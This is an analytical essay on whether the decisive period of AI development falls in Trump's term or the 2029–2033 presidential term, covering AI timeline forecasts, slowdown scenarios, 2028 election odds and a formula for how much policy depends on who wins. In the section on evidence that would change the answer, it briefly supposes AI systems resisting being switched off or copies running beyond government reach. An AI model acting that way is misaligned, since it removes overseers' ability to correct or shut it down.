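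If they are right, the choices that matter are already being made. According to the Los Angeles Times' *As vote nears, Trump's AI gamble fuels economic uncertainty* (2026), Trump rejected calls to negotiate limits on the most advanced models when Xi visited Washington in September. A writer who accepts this view should branch on what the sitting president does in 2027 and 2028. The November 2028 election would then belong on the branches where AI progressed more slowly than expected or somebody slowed it down.

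But even if AI takes over AI research early, the next president may still have something to decide. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes when AI takes over AI research from when the world passes a "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome in practice. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under, and thinks passing the point of no return that year is realistic but unlikely. A reader can therefore accept most of the AI Futures Project's forecast and still expect the 2028 winner to have real choices to make. The two positions differ mainly on how quickly automated research leads to systems that nobody can stop.

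Herd (2026) makes the best-known argument that the decisive period will fall in the next presidential term, in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*. He says that the most careful predictions put much of the probability in the 2029–2033 term, and concludes that people worried about AI should start looking for candidates now. His example is *AI 2040*, in which superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody acted. The same team's November forecast is earlier, so his argument has lost some of its original support. Metaculus forecasts still support it. The median for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025 and November 2030 in October 2026, both within the next term.

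OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has also called 2028 the AI election. In *Special Edition*, Lehane (2026) compares it with 1932, when Americans elected Franklin Roosevelt after industrialisation had transformed their lives. His description is weak evidence about timing, because voters can care most about AI in 2028 even if the important choices have already been made, and a company that faces regulation today has some interest in presenting the next election as the time to settle the rules.

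Another view is that no single presidential term is decisive. On Metaculus's general AI question, no term has a majority of the probability. For someone whose median is 24 years away, as in the last row of the illustrative table, neither of the next two terms matters much. Mowshowitz reaches a similar practical conclusion from much shorter timelines. He warns against plans that need more time than 2027 allows, and equally against plans that fail if the crucial events come later. On that reasoning, a scenario writer would keep one branch in which the sitting president makes the decisions and another in which a successor does.

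Forecasters' records give reasons to discount both the earliest and the latest forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated it the most, while the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Todd suggests reading a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. These results count against median forecasts that are decades away, although being wrong about 18 months of progress doesn't show how wrong someone is about the following 20 years.

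Early forecasts have been wrong too. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median forecast of January 2026 for weakly general AI. That date passed, and in June 2026 the Metaculus median was June 2028. By October it had moved ten months earlier.

These swings can change which president a scenario is about. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, across the January 2029 inauguration. An automated coder is an AI that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep. Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts moved later in 2025, from 2031 in April to 2035 in November. His median for a superhuman AI researcher then moved earlier, from about 2030 to 2027, after the METR report. Writers who build a scenario tree around one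 person's median will probably have to revise it.

### Evidence that would change the answer

The best evidence that the decisive period falls in the present term would be a similar acceleration at another company, preferably in data that outsiders can check. The growth of the speed-up matters as well as its size. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November. When they added an estimate of only 1.2-fold for May, their model's dates moved later, because the speed-up had grown more slowly than the model would otherwise have estimated. If the speed-up is still near 1.7-fold at the end of 2027, the next term becomes more likely. If no company has a superhuman AI researcher by mid-2028, even the slowest of the team's simple extrapolations will have been wrong.

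Evidence about whether governments can control AI systems could matter as much as evidence about how fast AI is advancing. In June 2026 the US government got Anthropic to take two models offline with a single order. If officials can still do that after AI systems do most AI research, the decisive period lasts beyond that point and may well reach January 2029. If a company's systems resist being switched off, or copies of them run where no government can reach them, the decisive period may end before AI systems do most AI research.

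A financial crash would push the decisive period later even if nobody chose to slow down, because AI companies need investment in data centres to keep expanding their computing power. Spending on data centres accounted for nearly all American economic growth last winter and spring, according to independent analyses cited by the Los Angeles Times. The economist Kenneth Rogoff told the newspaper that a stock market fall of 30% or more was entirely plausible, and that Trump could easily face a financial crisis before his term ends. After a crash, a reader who had expected the decisive period to fall in the present term would have good reason to expect it in the next term or later.

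### How a slowdown moves the decisive period

A deliberate slowdown would also make the decisive period more likely to fall in a later presidential term. Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, forecasts "broadly superhuman" AI by roughly the end of 2027 and wants AI companies to cut their research to about a quarter of its present pace, according to the Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*. If his forecast is right and the cut begins in December 2026, the remaining 13 months of work would take 52 months, and broadly superhuman AI would arrive around April 2031, under the next president. This assumes that every source of progress slows equally and that the slowdown lasts, which no company can guarantee on its own.

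The overlay shows how much the form and timing of a slowdown matter. All the rows below start from the illustrative two-year median.

| Slowdown (illustrative) | Before 20 January 2029 | In the 2029–2033 term | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53% | 39% | 8% |
| Two-year pause from December 2026 | 0% | 82% | 18% |
| Two-year pause from December 2027 | 19% | 63% | 18% |
| A quarter of the pace from December 2026 | 5% | 32% | 63% |

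If the pause starts a year later, there is a 19% chance that the decisive period begins before it. With either pause, most of the remaining probability falls in the next term, while the lasting slowdown moves most of it past 2033. Companies might keep buying chips during a pause and move faster afterwards, in which case the table overstates the delay.

Published forecasts differ in whether they allow for a slowdown, so they need adjusting before anyone compares them. The AI Futures Project explained in August that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, whereas Metaculus asks when an event will actually happen. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of the event falling in the present term at 70% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown at 25%. Their overall chance for the present term is then 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 10% = 55%. Part of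 the gap between the AI Futures Project and Metaculus may come from this difference in assumptions rather than from disagreement about the technology.

A slowdown that begins under Trump would make his term decisive in one sense, because his choice would have created the extra time. The next president would then decide whether to continue the slowdown. The 2028 election would matter more than it would have otherwise, because more of the decisive period would remain on inauguration day.

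The next president can also change when the decisive period falls. With the same two-year median, if the milestone hasn't arrived by January 2029 and the winner leaves the pace alone, it has an 83% chance of arriving during their term. If the winner instead cuts the pace to a quarter for the whole term, those four years bring only one year's worth of progress, and the chance falls to about 39%. A writer who branches on the 2028 election therefore needs a separate forecast of AI progress for each branch.

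## How likely each election outcome is

A scenario that branches on the 2028 election needs a probability for each outcome as well as a forecast of AI progress. After the midterms of 3 November 2026, prediction markets, where traders bet money on future events, gave the Democrats about a two-in-three chance of winning the presidency. That is a reasonable starting estimate but an uncertain one, because the vote is two years away, neither party has a nominee, and the Democrats had just won the midterms by more than almost any forecaster expected.

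### Base rates, polls, models and markets

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which something happened. Forecasters can use a base rate years before an election because it requires no information about the candidates, but the result depends heavily on which cases they count as similar. Here is how often the president's party has kept the White House since the Second World War.

| Past elections to compare with | President's party won |
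| --- | --- |
| All presidential elections, 1948–2024 | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Elections without the sitting president on the ballot | 1 of 8 (13%) |
| Elections after midterms in which the president's party lost both chambers | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The second row fits 2028 best, since Trump can't run. But it covers only eight elections, and three of them (1960, 1968 and 2000) had popular-vote margins of less than a point. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, which gives Republicans a 20% chance (2 in 10). The third row looks much better for them, but its three winners, Harry Truman, Dwight Eisenhower and Bill Clinton, were all sitting presidents seeking another term. The experts in The New York Sun's *Midterms Over, Presidential Hopefuls in Both Parties Begin Hinting at Announcement Plans* (2026) also caution that midterms are a poor guide to the next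 presidential result.

Since 1998, polling averages from the last three weeks of a campaign have typically missed the result by about 2.8 points (Morris, 2026, *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*). The popular vote margin was smaller than that in four of the seven presidential elections from 2000 to 2024.

A forecasting model combines polls with base rates and other information, such as the president's approval rating, and simulates the election thousands of times. If a party wins 79% of the simulations, its estimated chance of winning is 79%.

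On a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. HR News' *Betting on the Ballot* (2026) points out that traders can read the polls and correct for their faults, but are a self-selected group who may not resemble the electorate. Many prices are based on very little money. According to Pew Research Center's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026), people traded on around 34,000 election questions on the two main American markets in 2026, and nearly half of the questions attracted less than $1,000 each.

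### What anyone can know two years ahead

All of these methods are weak two years before a presidential election. *The Timeline of Presidential Elections* (Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien, 2012) compared polls with results from 1952 to 2008 and found that polls taken about 300 days before the vote had little relation to the outcome.

Early polls have a mixed record of predicting presidential nominees. Hillary Clinton and Rudy Giuliani led most national polls for the 2008 nominations, and both lost. After the 2014 midterms, few pollsters were asking Republicans about Trump, who won the 2016 nomination. Joe Biden led among Democrats after the 2018 midterms and won the 2020 nomination.

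Markets haven't been clearly better. In November 2022 Ron DeSantis won re-election as governor of Florida by 19 points, and traders made him the favourite for the 2024 Republican nomination, although Trump led most polls of Republicans. Trump beat him easily. The current favourite for 2028, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, rose in much the same way, through an impressive midterm re-election. Ossoff may do better than DeSantis did, but the similarity is a reason not to build a timeline around him.

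Prices for individual candidates also move a lot before anybody votes. In March 2026, Vice President JD Vance had a 36% chance of winning the Republican nomination, according to *GOP Vs. Dems* (Torres, 2026). His price on Polymarket fell from about 53% in early September to 44% on 20 October, according to *JD Vance and Marco Rubio Are Both Losing Ground in 2028 Race* (Stevenson, 2026). On Kalshi, the other large market, it was 34% by 12 November. Some of the October fall came after Vance said he might not run, although the economist Koleman Strumpf told Stevenson that traders weren't reading much into the remark.

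A party's price ought to be steadier, because a Democrat can win whoever the nominee turns out to be.

### The odds for 2028

*Todo apunta a un presidente demócrata después de Trump* (2026), a post-midterm column in El Siglo de Durango, reports that Kalshi gives Democrats a 67% chance of winning the presidency after Trump and Republicans 33%, while Polymarket gives them 65% and 33%. It also cites a Politico poll in which 52% of Americans expected a Democrat to win, 28% expected a Republican and 20% didn't know.

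The next table compares Kalshi's odds for individual candidates before and after the midterms. The earlier figures come from a reader's comment on *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, and the later ones from Blaze Media's *Who's running in 2028?* (2026).

| Candidate | Some weeks before the midterms | 12 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jon Ossoff (D) | 11% | 20% |
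| JD Vance (R) | 22% | 13% |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D) | 13% | 9.6% |
| Marco Rubio (R) | 13% | 9.4% |
| Gavin Newsom (D) | 9% | 8.4% |
| Ron DeSantis (R) | Under 5% | 6.2% |

These six people account for only two thirds of the probability in November. Most of the rest belongs to other Democrats, none of whom had more than about 6%.

Dividing a candidate's chance of winning the presidency by their chance of winning the nomination gives a rough estimate of their chance in the general election if nominated. On 12 November, Rubio, the secretary of state, had a 9.4% chance of the presidency and an 18% chance of the nomination, which implies a 52% chance in the general election. The same calculation gives 38% for Vance and 36% for DeSantis. The gap might mean that traders think Rubio would be the strongest Republican nominee, but a price change of a cent or two in either market would move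 these figures by several points.

Polls and markets differ on the Republican front-runner. An Emerson College poll released on 19 November put Rubio first with 44%, according to Womenz Mag's *Jon Ossoff leading Kamala Harris to become Dems' 2028 presidential candidate* (2026). Among Democrats, it had Ossoff at 17%, Kamala Harris at 16%, Ocasio-Cortez at 15% and Pete Buttigieg at 14%. That is close to a four-way tie in a poll of 1,000 voters from both parties. Ossoff may not run, since he has promised to serve his full Senate term.

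For a timeline that branches on the winning party, a 65% chance of a Democratic win is a sensible default. It falls between the 80% that the small-sample base rate suggests and the 55% from counting every election since 1948. A careful writer would also check whether anything important in the timeline changes at 50% or 80%.

### Why long shots cost too much

On 27 August, Polymarket's *Democratic Presidential Nominee 2028* market priced 38 people below 1% each, and their prices added up to about 13%. Oprah Winfrey, George Clooney, LeBron James and Barack Obama were each at 0.3%, though the Constitution bars Obama from being elected president again. Traders had exchanged $54 million on Winfrey and $15 million on Ocasio-Cortez, who was then the favourite.

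Traders gain little by correcting such prices. A trader who bets against Winfrey puts up 99.8 cents and collects a dollar once the party nominates someone else, a profit of 0.2% over about two years. Polymarket advertises earnings of 3.25% on this market, which may offset the cost of tying up the money, but the incentive to correct the price is still small.

Prices on constitutional crises have the same problem, and could mislead a scenario writer more seriously. Torres's March list gave Trump a 6% chance of the Republican nomination. In June, Octagon AI, a service that compares market prices with its own model, showed a market price of 25% for Trump running for a third term, compared with 17% from its model. For the 2028 election taking place, the market price was 92.5% and the model's estimate was 97%. Each of those markets had traded less than $90,000. A writer might still want a branch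 in which the election doesn't happen, because it would change so much, but the 7.5% chance implied by the market is weak evidence for how likely that is.

Closer to a vote, markets can make the opposite mistake and underprice serious underdogs. Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, compared Kalshi's odds on the eve of 645 primaries in 2026 with the results. In the races it classed as competitive, underdogs won roughly 30% more often than the prices implied, HR News reports. This is a single analysis, and the group has a point of view on election betting. The best example in the analysis is Angie Nixon, who won Florida's Democratic Senate primary by more than ten points after Kalshi had given her a 5% chance.

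A timeline can group celebrities and other very unlikely candidates into a single "somebody else" branch, because there is a real chance of a surprise nominee even when each named long shot is overpriced.

### The midterms as a test

Most forecasters got the direction right in November 2026. In *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, Morris (2026) lists their final odds and grades his own model, FiftyPlusOne, against its rivals.

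| Forecaster | Democrats win the House | Democrats win the Senate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist | 92–93% | 52% |

Morris uses the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. For the Senate, his 79% scores about 0.04 and The Economist's 52% scores 0.23. But on a single event, the most confident forecaster on the winning side always scores best. Someone who had said 100% in January without looking at a poll would have scored a perfect zero. Morris also writes that his forecast for control of Congress beat Kalshi's on all 95 days from 1 August, but those days all concern one election, so they amount to far fewer than 95 independent tests.

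Nearly everybody underestimated the size of the Democratic win. Stevenson's *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (2026) reports that Democrats gained nine Senate seats for a 56–44 majority and won all six races that the Cook Political Report had rated toss-ups. One of the six was in Kansas, which hadn't elected a Democratic senator in nearly a century. Blaze Media's *As polls faltered, prediction markets knew a blue wave was coming* (2026) reports that the Republican there had at least an 80% chance on Polymarket for most of the year, and that traders switched to the Democrat only on 30 October. In the House, Democrats were heading for 255 to 260 seats, well above the 235 they won in 2018. They led the national House vote by about 14 points, compared with 9 in the final polls.

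Forecasters had considered such a result possible but unlikely. On the eve of the election, Polymarket gave about a 6% chance of a Democratic lead of 14 to 16 points in the House vote. Six days after the election it gave 82%, according to The Rio Times' *Traders Eye 14 to 16 Point Democratic Win* (2026). The Economist's model had given Democrats an 8% chance of winning at least 56 Senate seats. The top of its 95% range for the House was 259 Democratic seats, one fewer than the party was on track to win, writes the magazine's data editor, Rosenheck, in *A post mortem of our election model*.

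The polling error behind this was fairly ordinary. Morris found that Democrats beat their polls by 3.5 points on average, the fourth-largest miss in the 15 national elections since 1998, so a miss at least that large happens in about one election in four. But most of the errors were in the same direction. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) found that polls understated the Democratic margin by at least two points in 21 of 27 races for governor and senator.

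A polling error shared across races makes extreme results far more likely. Suppose six races are exact toss-ups. If they were independent, a given party would win all six with probability 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Now suppose the polls have a national error that is equally likely to favour either party, and that the party it favours independently has an 80% chance of winning each race. Each race is still a toss-up in advance, but a given party's chance of winning all six rises to 0.5 × 0.8⁶ + 0.5 × 0.2⁶, or about 13%.

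The direction of the next error is harder to predict. The 2026 elections were the first since 2012 in which polls underestimated Democrats overall, so correcting for the recent pattern would have made the error larger. Morris mainly blames pollsters' methods for identifying likely voters, especially those that relied most on past voting.

Rosenheck's model did try to predict the polls' error. Polls have tended to exaggerate the lead of whichever party is ahead, so the model shrank the Democrats' lead. It also assumed that undecided voters would mostly turn against the president's party. In the last weeks the undecided share fell from 9.4% to 6.9%, the lowest in a midterm since 1966, and fewer of those voters than expected went to the Democrats. The model cut the Democrats' chance of winning the Senate from 62% to 52% while their polls in individual Senate races were improving. When Rosenheck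 replaced that part of the model with a simple penalty for the president's party, the chance rose to 68%. He concludes that it is easy to fit a model too closely to about 40 elections, and that testing it on extreme inputs could help it behave as intended.

Election models could be less reliable in 2028 if AI has by then produced an economy unlike any in the polling record, so a writer should give unusually large wins by either party more weight than a model does. Branching on the size of a win also helps when the size matters. A timeline written in October 2026 whose "Democratic Senate" branch assumed 51 seats would have had the right party in charge, but with a majority that Republicans could easily reverse in one good election.

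### President, House and Senate together

The same shared swing affects races for the White House and both chambers of Congress. Four days before the midterms, Polymarket's *Balance of Power* priced a Democratic win in both chambers at 71%, a Democratic House with a Republican Senate at 23%, a Republican win in both at 6%, and a Republican House with a Democratic Senate at under 1%. Adding these up gives Democrats about a 94% chance of winning the House and 72% for the Senate. Treating the chambers as independent and multiplying their odds would give Republicans less than a 2% chance of winning both, about a third of the market price, and more than a 4% chance of winning only the House.

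Prices for combined House and Senate outcomes also change over time. In March, a Kalshi contract listed in Solflare's *2026 Midterms* put the chance of Democrats winning both chambers at 46%, and of a Democratic House with a Republican Senate at 40%.

The 2028 elections could produce eight combinations of party control across the presidency, House and Senate. The following table groups them into six, with illustrative probabilities based on a 65% chance of a Democratic president.

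| Illustrative | Democrats hold both chambers | Split Congress | Republicans hold both chambers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrat wins the presidency | 57% | 7% | 1% | 65% |
| Republican wins the presidency | 11% | 15% | 9% | 35% |
| Total | 68% | 22% | 10% | 100% |

In the table, a Democratic winner gets a Democratic Congress 88% of the time, and a Republican winner gets a Republican Congress only 26% of the time. Multiplying the separate totals for the presidency and Congress would give 44% instead of 57% for a Democratic president with a Democratic Congress, and 3.5% instead of 9% for a Republican president with a Republican Congress. A scenario in which the new president needs Congress to pass a law has to use the 88% and 26% figures.

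The Republican figure is low because of the 2026 result. Only about a third of the Senate is up for election in 2028, and most of the seats that Democrats gained aren't up again until 2032. Republicans would need a net gain of six seats to control the Senate, even with a Republican vice president to break ties. A Republican who won in 2028 might well be the first new president in decades to take office without their party controlling both chambers.

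Prediction markets are little help with this table. In June, before the midterms, Octagon AI listed a market price of 41% for a Democratic sweep of the presidency, House and Senate in 2028 and 28% for a Republican sweep, on about $222,000 of trading. The Republican price now looks much too high. Pew Research Center counted $3.1 billion traded on the 2028 presidential race by November, but less than $500,000 on Congress.

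### How AI could move the vote

AI doesn't seem to have decided many votes in 2026. The Cato Institute (2026) cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which fewer than 1% of voters called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In a Gallup poll, it ranked tenth of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. The AP Voter Poll found that voters were mainly angry about high prices and tired of Trump, according to the Associated Press.

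Cato also reports that 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This can be consistent with the results on voters' most important issue, because people can name several major factors but only one most important issue. Voters who called AI a major factor were more likely to choose the Democrat, but this doesn't show that the issue changed their votes, since many may already have been Democrats.

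Data centre measures were the closest AI came to being on the ballot. *2026 US midterms likely to reshape cybersecurity, AI policy*, in The News International, cites a CNBC count of 41 such measures in 10 states. It reports that voters rejected all but one, whereas Cato writes that measures to restrict data centres mostly passed, 21 of them in Ohio. The most likely explanation is that voters opposed the data centres, rather than the measures, in nearly every case. The measures ranged from outright bans to zoning rules, and people may have been voting more on what gets built near their homes than on AI.

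AI companies and their critics also spent on the campaign. Leading the Future, an industry-funded group of political committees backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Trump (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

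The number of winners such a group backed is a poor measure of its influence, because the group can choose candidates who would have won anyway. Better-funded candidates had mixed results in the year's races. Nixon's opponent in Florida outspent her about 16 to 1 and lost, and Abdul El-Sayed narrowly won Michigan's Democratic Senate primary against a much better-funded rival.

AI could matter far more to voters by 2028. Herd, who wants voters to look for a president worried about AI, argues that opinion can shift suddenly, as it did just before the Covid lockdowns, and that people haven't yet seen large job losses or a hack that affects them personally. A commenter replies that anger over jobs would probably be directed into debates about immigration, and that hacks affect too few people to become a major issue. The 2026 polls support the commenter for now, but they can't really test Herd's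 claim, which depends on AI doing visible damage first.

A timeline in which AI puts many people out of work before November 2028 should therefore have different election odds from one in which it doesn't. With illustrative numbers:

- Job shock before the vote (25% likely): the Democrat wins with probability 80%.
- No job shock (75% likely): the Democrat wins with probability 60%.

The Democrat's overall chance is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 60% = 65%, the same as before. But multiplying the 25% chance of a job shock by the overall odds gives the wrong probability for each combination. The chance of a job shock followed by a Republican win is 0.25 × 20% = 5%, while 25% × 35% gives almost 9%. The election result is also evidence about the economy that the new president inherits. The chance that the shock has happened is 31% after a Democratic win (20 ÷ 65) and 14% after a Republican win (5 ÷ 35).

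The odds should also depend on the forecast of AI progress. Someone who expects AI to automate most office work in 2027 should probably give the Democrats a better chance than someone who expects it in the 2030s, because voters usually punish the party in power for a bad economy. A financial crash that began with AI companies would have a similar effect.

A major incident could move the odds the other way. Fisher (2026) notes in *US midterms 2026* that since 1954 Democrats have won the House in every midterm under a Republican president except 2002, when the country was probably still rallying round George W. Bush after the attacks of September 2001. A foreign cyberattack that used AI might help a Republican candidate in the same way, while an accident at an American AI company that the government had declined to regulate would more likely hurt one. To set the odds after a "major AI incident",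 a scenario writer therefore has to decide who caused it and whom voters would blame.

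## How much AI policy depends on who wins

To decide whether an election deserves a branch, a scenario writer needs to know each candidate's odds and the policy gap, which is how much the probability of a given AI policy differs between the possible winners. Together, the odds and the gap determine the branch weight, which is how much of the uncertainty about that policy goes away when people learn who won.

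### The formula

The calculation needs three numbers:

- p, the chance that party A wins
- a, the chance of the policy if A wins
- b, the chance of the policy if B wins

Before the vote, the overall chance of the policy is q = pa + (1 − p)b.

The Brier score, which Morris used to grade the midterm forecasts, can also measure the uncertainty about a policy. A forecaster who gives a policy probability q will score (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't. Weighting each score by its probability gives q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q², which simplifies to q(1 − q), the variance. The variance is 0.25 when the policy is as likely as not and zero when it is certain or impossible.

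On election night the forecast moves. If A wins, it goes from q to a, a distance of (1 − p)(a − b). If B wins, it goes from q to b, a distance of p(a − b) in the other direction. The average squared move is:

p × (1 − p)²(a − b)² + (1 − p) × p²(a − b)² = p(1 − p)(a − b)²

That is the part of the variance that the election accounts for. The branch weight is this part divided by the total:

Branch weight = p(1 − p)(a − b)² ÷ q(1 − q)

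Suppose A has a 55% chance of winning, and the policy has a 70% chance of happening if A wins and a 40% chance if B wins.

- Overall chance: 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.565
- Total variance: 0.565 × 0.435 = 0.246
- Part that the election accounts for: 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.30² = 0.022
- Branch weight: 0.022 ÷ 0.246 = 9%

With a gap of 30 points, the election explains only 9% of the variance, because a 70% chance and a 40% chance are both far from certainty. Whoever wins, the outcome still depends on Congress, the courts, the economy and the behaviour of AI systems. The formula also squares the gap, so small gaps explain very little of the variance. Here are some other illustrative gaps, with the same 55% chance that A wins.

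| Chance if A wins | Chance if B wins | Gap | Branch weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 50% | 10 points | 1% |
| 70% | 40% | 30 points | 9% |
| 80% | 30% | 50 points | 25% |
| 90% | 20% | 70 points | 50% |

The election accounts for half of the variance only when the gap reaches about 70 points.

The weight also depends on each candidate's chance of winning and on how close the policy's two probabilities are to 0% or 100%. If A's chance of winning were 95%, the 30-point gap in the worked example would have a weight of only 2%. If instead the policy had a 30% chance under A and no chance under B, the same gap would have a weight of 16%, because a win for B would rule the policy out.

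A low branch weight can still matter to someone who has to act. In the worked example, a person who bets on the likelier result before the vote will be wrong 43.5% of the time. After the vote, that person bets on the policy if A won and against it if B won, and is wrong 34.5% of the time, so learning the winner prevents about one mistake in five. The weight also doesn't measure the stakes. If an agreement to stop building dangerous AI had a 3% chance under one president and a 1% chance under another, the branch weight would be tiny, but some readers would care more about those two points than about any tax or export rule.

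### Platforms, bills and votes

Estimating a and b is hard. A party's platform is a good guide to what new leaders will try, but a worse guide to the laws they will pass. Trump repealed Biden's AI order on his first day, as his party's platform had promised, while Labour's promised bill on powerful models in Britain has been delayed. The American parties won't adopt their next platforms until the summer of 2028, so until then writers have to rely on votes, bills and statements.

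Senators' votes are a poor guide to what a president of their party will do alone, so they can understate the gap between the parties on AI policy. The parties seemed to agree when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a freeze on state AI laws, but five months later a Republican president ordered the Justice Department to challenge those laws.

Individual politicians' statements can make the gap look too large. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who wants her party to begin with a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. The chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus endorsed her post. Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". Treating these statements as the two parties' positions would put the gap near 100 points, which is too high because Ansari is one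 of more than 250 House Democrats, and MeriTalk also describes a bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley that would make AI developers legally liable for harm.

A forecaster can turn such evidence into a number by estimating separately whether the winner would try to pass a policy and whether the attempt would succeed. For the licensing law, suppose a Democratic president would push for it with probability 70% and succeed in half of those cases, which gives 35%. A Republican would push for it with probability 25% and succeed in 60% of those cases, because Senate Democrats would help, which gives 15%. The difference is 20 points, much less than the 45-point difference in the probability of trying.

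### Conditional questions

Forecasters can also estimate the policy gap directly. In April 2025, traders on a small play-money market, *Will an American presidential candidate in 2028 run on a platform*, gave a 16% chance that some candidate would run on pausing or nationalising artificial general intelligence. The question counts anyone who appears in a major party's primary debate, so a candidate who wins 2% in Iowa could resolve it as yes. Because it covers only the campaign, it doesn't estimate how policy would differ after each result.

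A more useful pair of questions would be "If a Democrat wins in 2028, will a federal licensing law pass by 20 January 2031?" and the same question about a Republican. A market can either refund all stakes in the question that doesn't apply or sell contracts on the combinations. If, for illustration, "Democrat wins and the law passes" costs 23 cents and "Democrat wins" costs 65 cents, the implied chance of the law under a Democrat is 23 ÷ 65, or 35%. If "Republican wins and the law passes" costs 5 cents and "Republican wins" costs 35 cents, the implied chance under a Republican is 14%. Estimates based on cheap contracts are less reliable, because a one-cent pricing error in the 5-cent contract would move the 14% by three points, and traders tend to overprice long shots.

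### Market prices on election night

Share prices provide a third estimate, from people with money at stake. On 2 November 2004, exit polls wrongly indicated that George W. Bush was losing to John Kerry, which created something close to an experiment. In *Partisan Impacts on the Economy*, Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) tracked a contract that paid $10 if Bush won. After the exit polls leaked at about 3 p.m., its price fell from $5.50 to $3, and futures on the S&P 500 share index fell by nearly 1%. By midnight, as officials counted votes, the contract had risen to $9.50 and the futures had gained about 1.5%. Hardly any other financial news came out that night, so the changing odds are the most likely explanation for the moves in futures.

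The researchers compared the two series at ten-minute and thirty-minute intervals from noon until six the next morning. They estimated that shares were worth 1.5–2% more with Bush as president than with Kerry, and that ten-year interest rates were about 0.11–0.12 percentage points higher. For the 2000 election, they estimated that shares in general were worth at least 1.5% more under Bush than under Al Gore, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 at least 3.5% more. They also used old betting markets to reconstruct the odds for elections back to 1880, and the results suggest that a Republican victory raised share prices by 2–3%.

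These results are evidence against the theory that competing candidates end up with the same policies because both try to win the voter in the middle. If traders had believed that in 2004, changes in the odds that night would not have moved share prices. The 2% difference is modest, though, and it measures what traders expected rather than what happened. The team notes that earlier research had found much higher returns under Democratic presidents, and that the platforms were too complex for it to tell which policies moved prices.

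Somebody could repeat the exercise with AI companies in 2028. Suppose, for illustration, that the Democrat's chance of winning rises from 50% to 90% on election night while AI companies' shares fall 2% relative to the rest of the market. Dividing 2% by the 0.4 rise in probability implies that the companies would be worth 5% less under the Democrat than under the other candidate. A writer could use that estimate to revise a timeline the next day, but it would combine the effects of licensing, taxes, export rules and electricity policy.

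Option prices can provide a measure of political uncertainty before a vote. A put option is a kind of insurance that pays out if prices fall below a set level before it expires. *The Price of Political Uncertainty* (Kelly, Pastor and Veronesi, 2014) uses option prices from 20 countries, with 64 election observations and 216 summit observations. It compares options that were still running on the day of a national election or global summit with options of the same length that expired just before the event or began after it.

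Options that spanned an event cost about 5.1% more. The extra cost was larger for options that insured against big falls, at 9.6% for those that paid out only after a 5% drop and 16% for those that needed a 10% drop. The extra cost was about 8% when the economy was weak and 1% when it was strong. It also rose when the polls were closer, which is consistent with the p(1 − p) term in the branch-weight formula.

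An option's price reflects how far the market might move either way, so it resembles the branch weight more than the policy gap. In Kelly and colleagues' sample, ordinary options implied yearly volatility of 27.8%, and those that spanned a political event implied about 29.2%. Comparing the squares of these figures, which are variances, suggests that the event accounts for roughly a tenth of the variance that investors expected over the option's life. This probably overstates the event's share, since part of the extra price is a reward for bearing the risk. Even around events that the researchers picked because they could change policy, most of the risk that investors priced in came from other sources.

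### Conditional and causal gaps

A policy can be more likely under one winner even if the winner doesn't cause it. In the previous section's example, there is a 25% chance of a job shock before the vote, and a Democrat wins 80% of the time after a shock and 60% otherwise. Suppose Congress passes a licensing law with probability 60% after a shock and 20% otherwise, whoever is president. All of these numbers are illustrative.

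A Democratic victory is evidence that the shock has happened, so the chance of a law is 32% if a Democrat wins and 26% if a Republican wins. A forecaster should use this six-point gap, but the choice of president doesn't cause any of it, because by assumption either winner would sign the same law.

Snowberg and colleagues found that the two kinds of gap can differ widely. Bush's apparent effect on share prices was about ten times as large in daily prices from June 2003 to October 2004 as in the election-night data. Most of that larger effect came from the economy helping Bush, or from good news that helped both him and share prices. For oil, the daily data gave the wrong sign, because cheap oil improved his chances while his victory raised the price.

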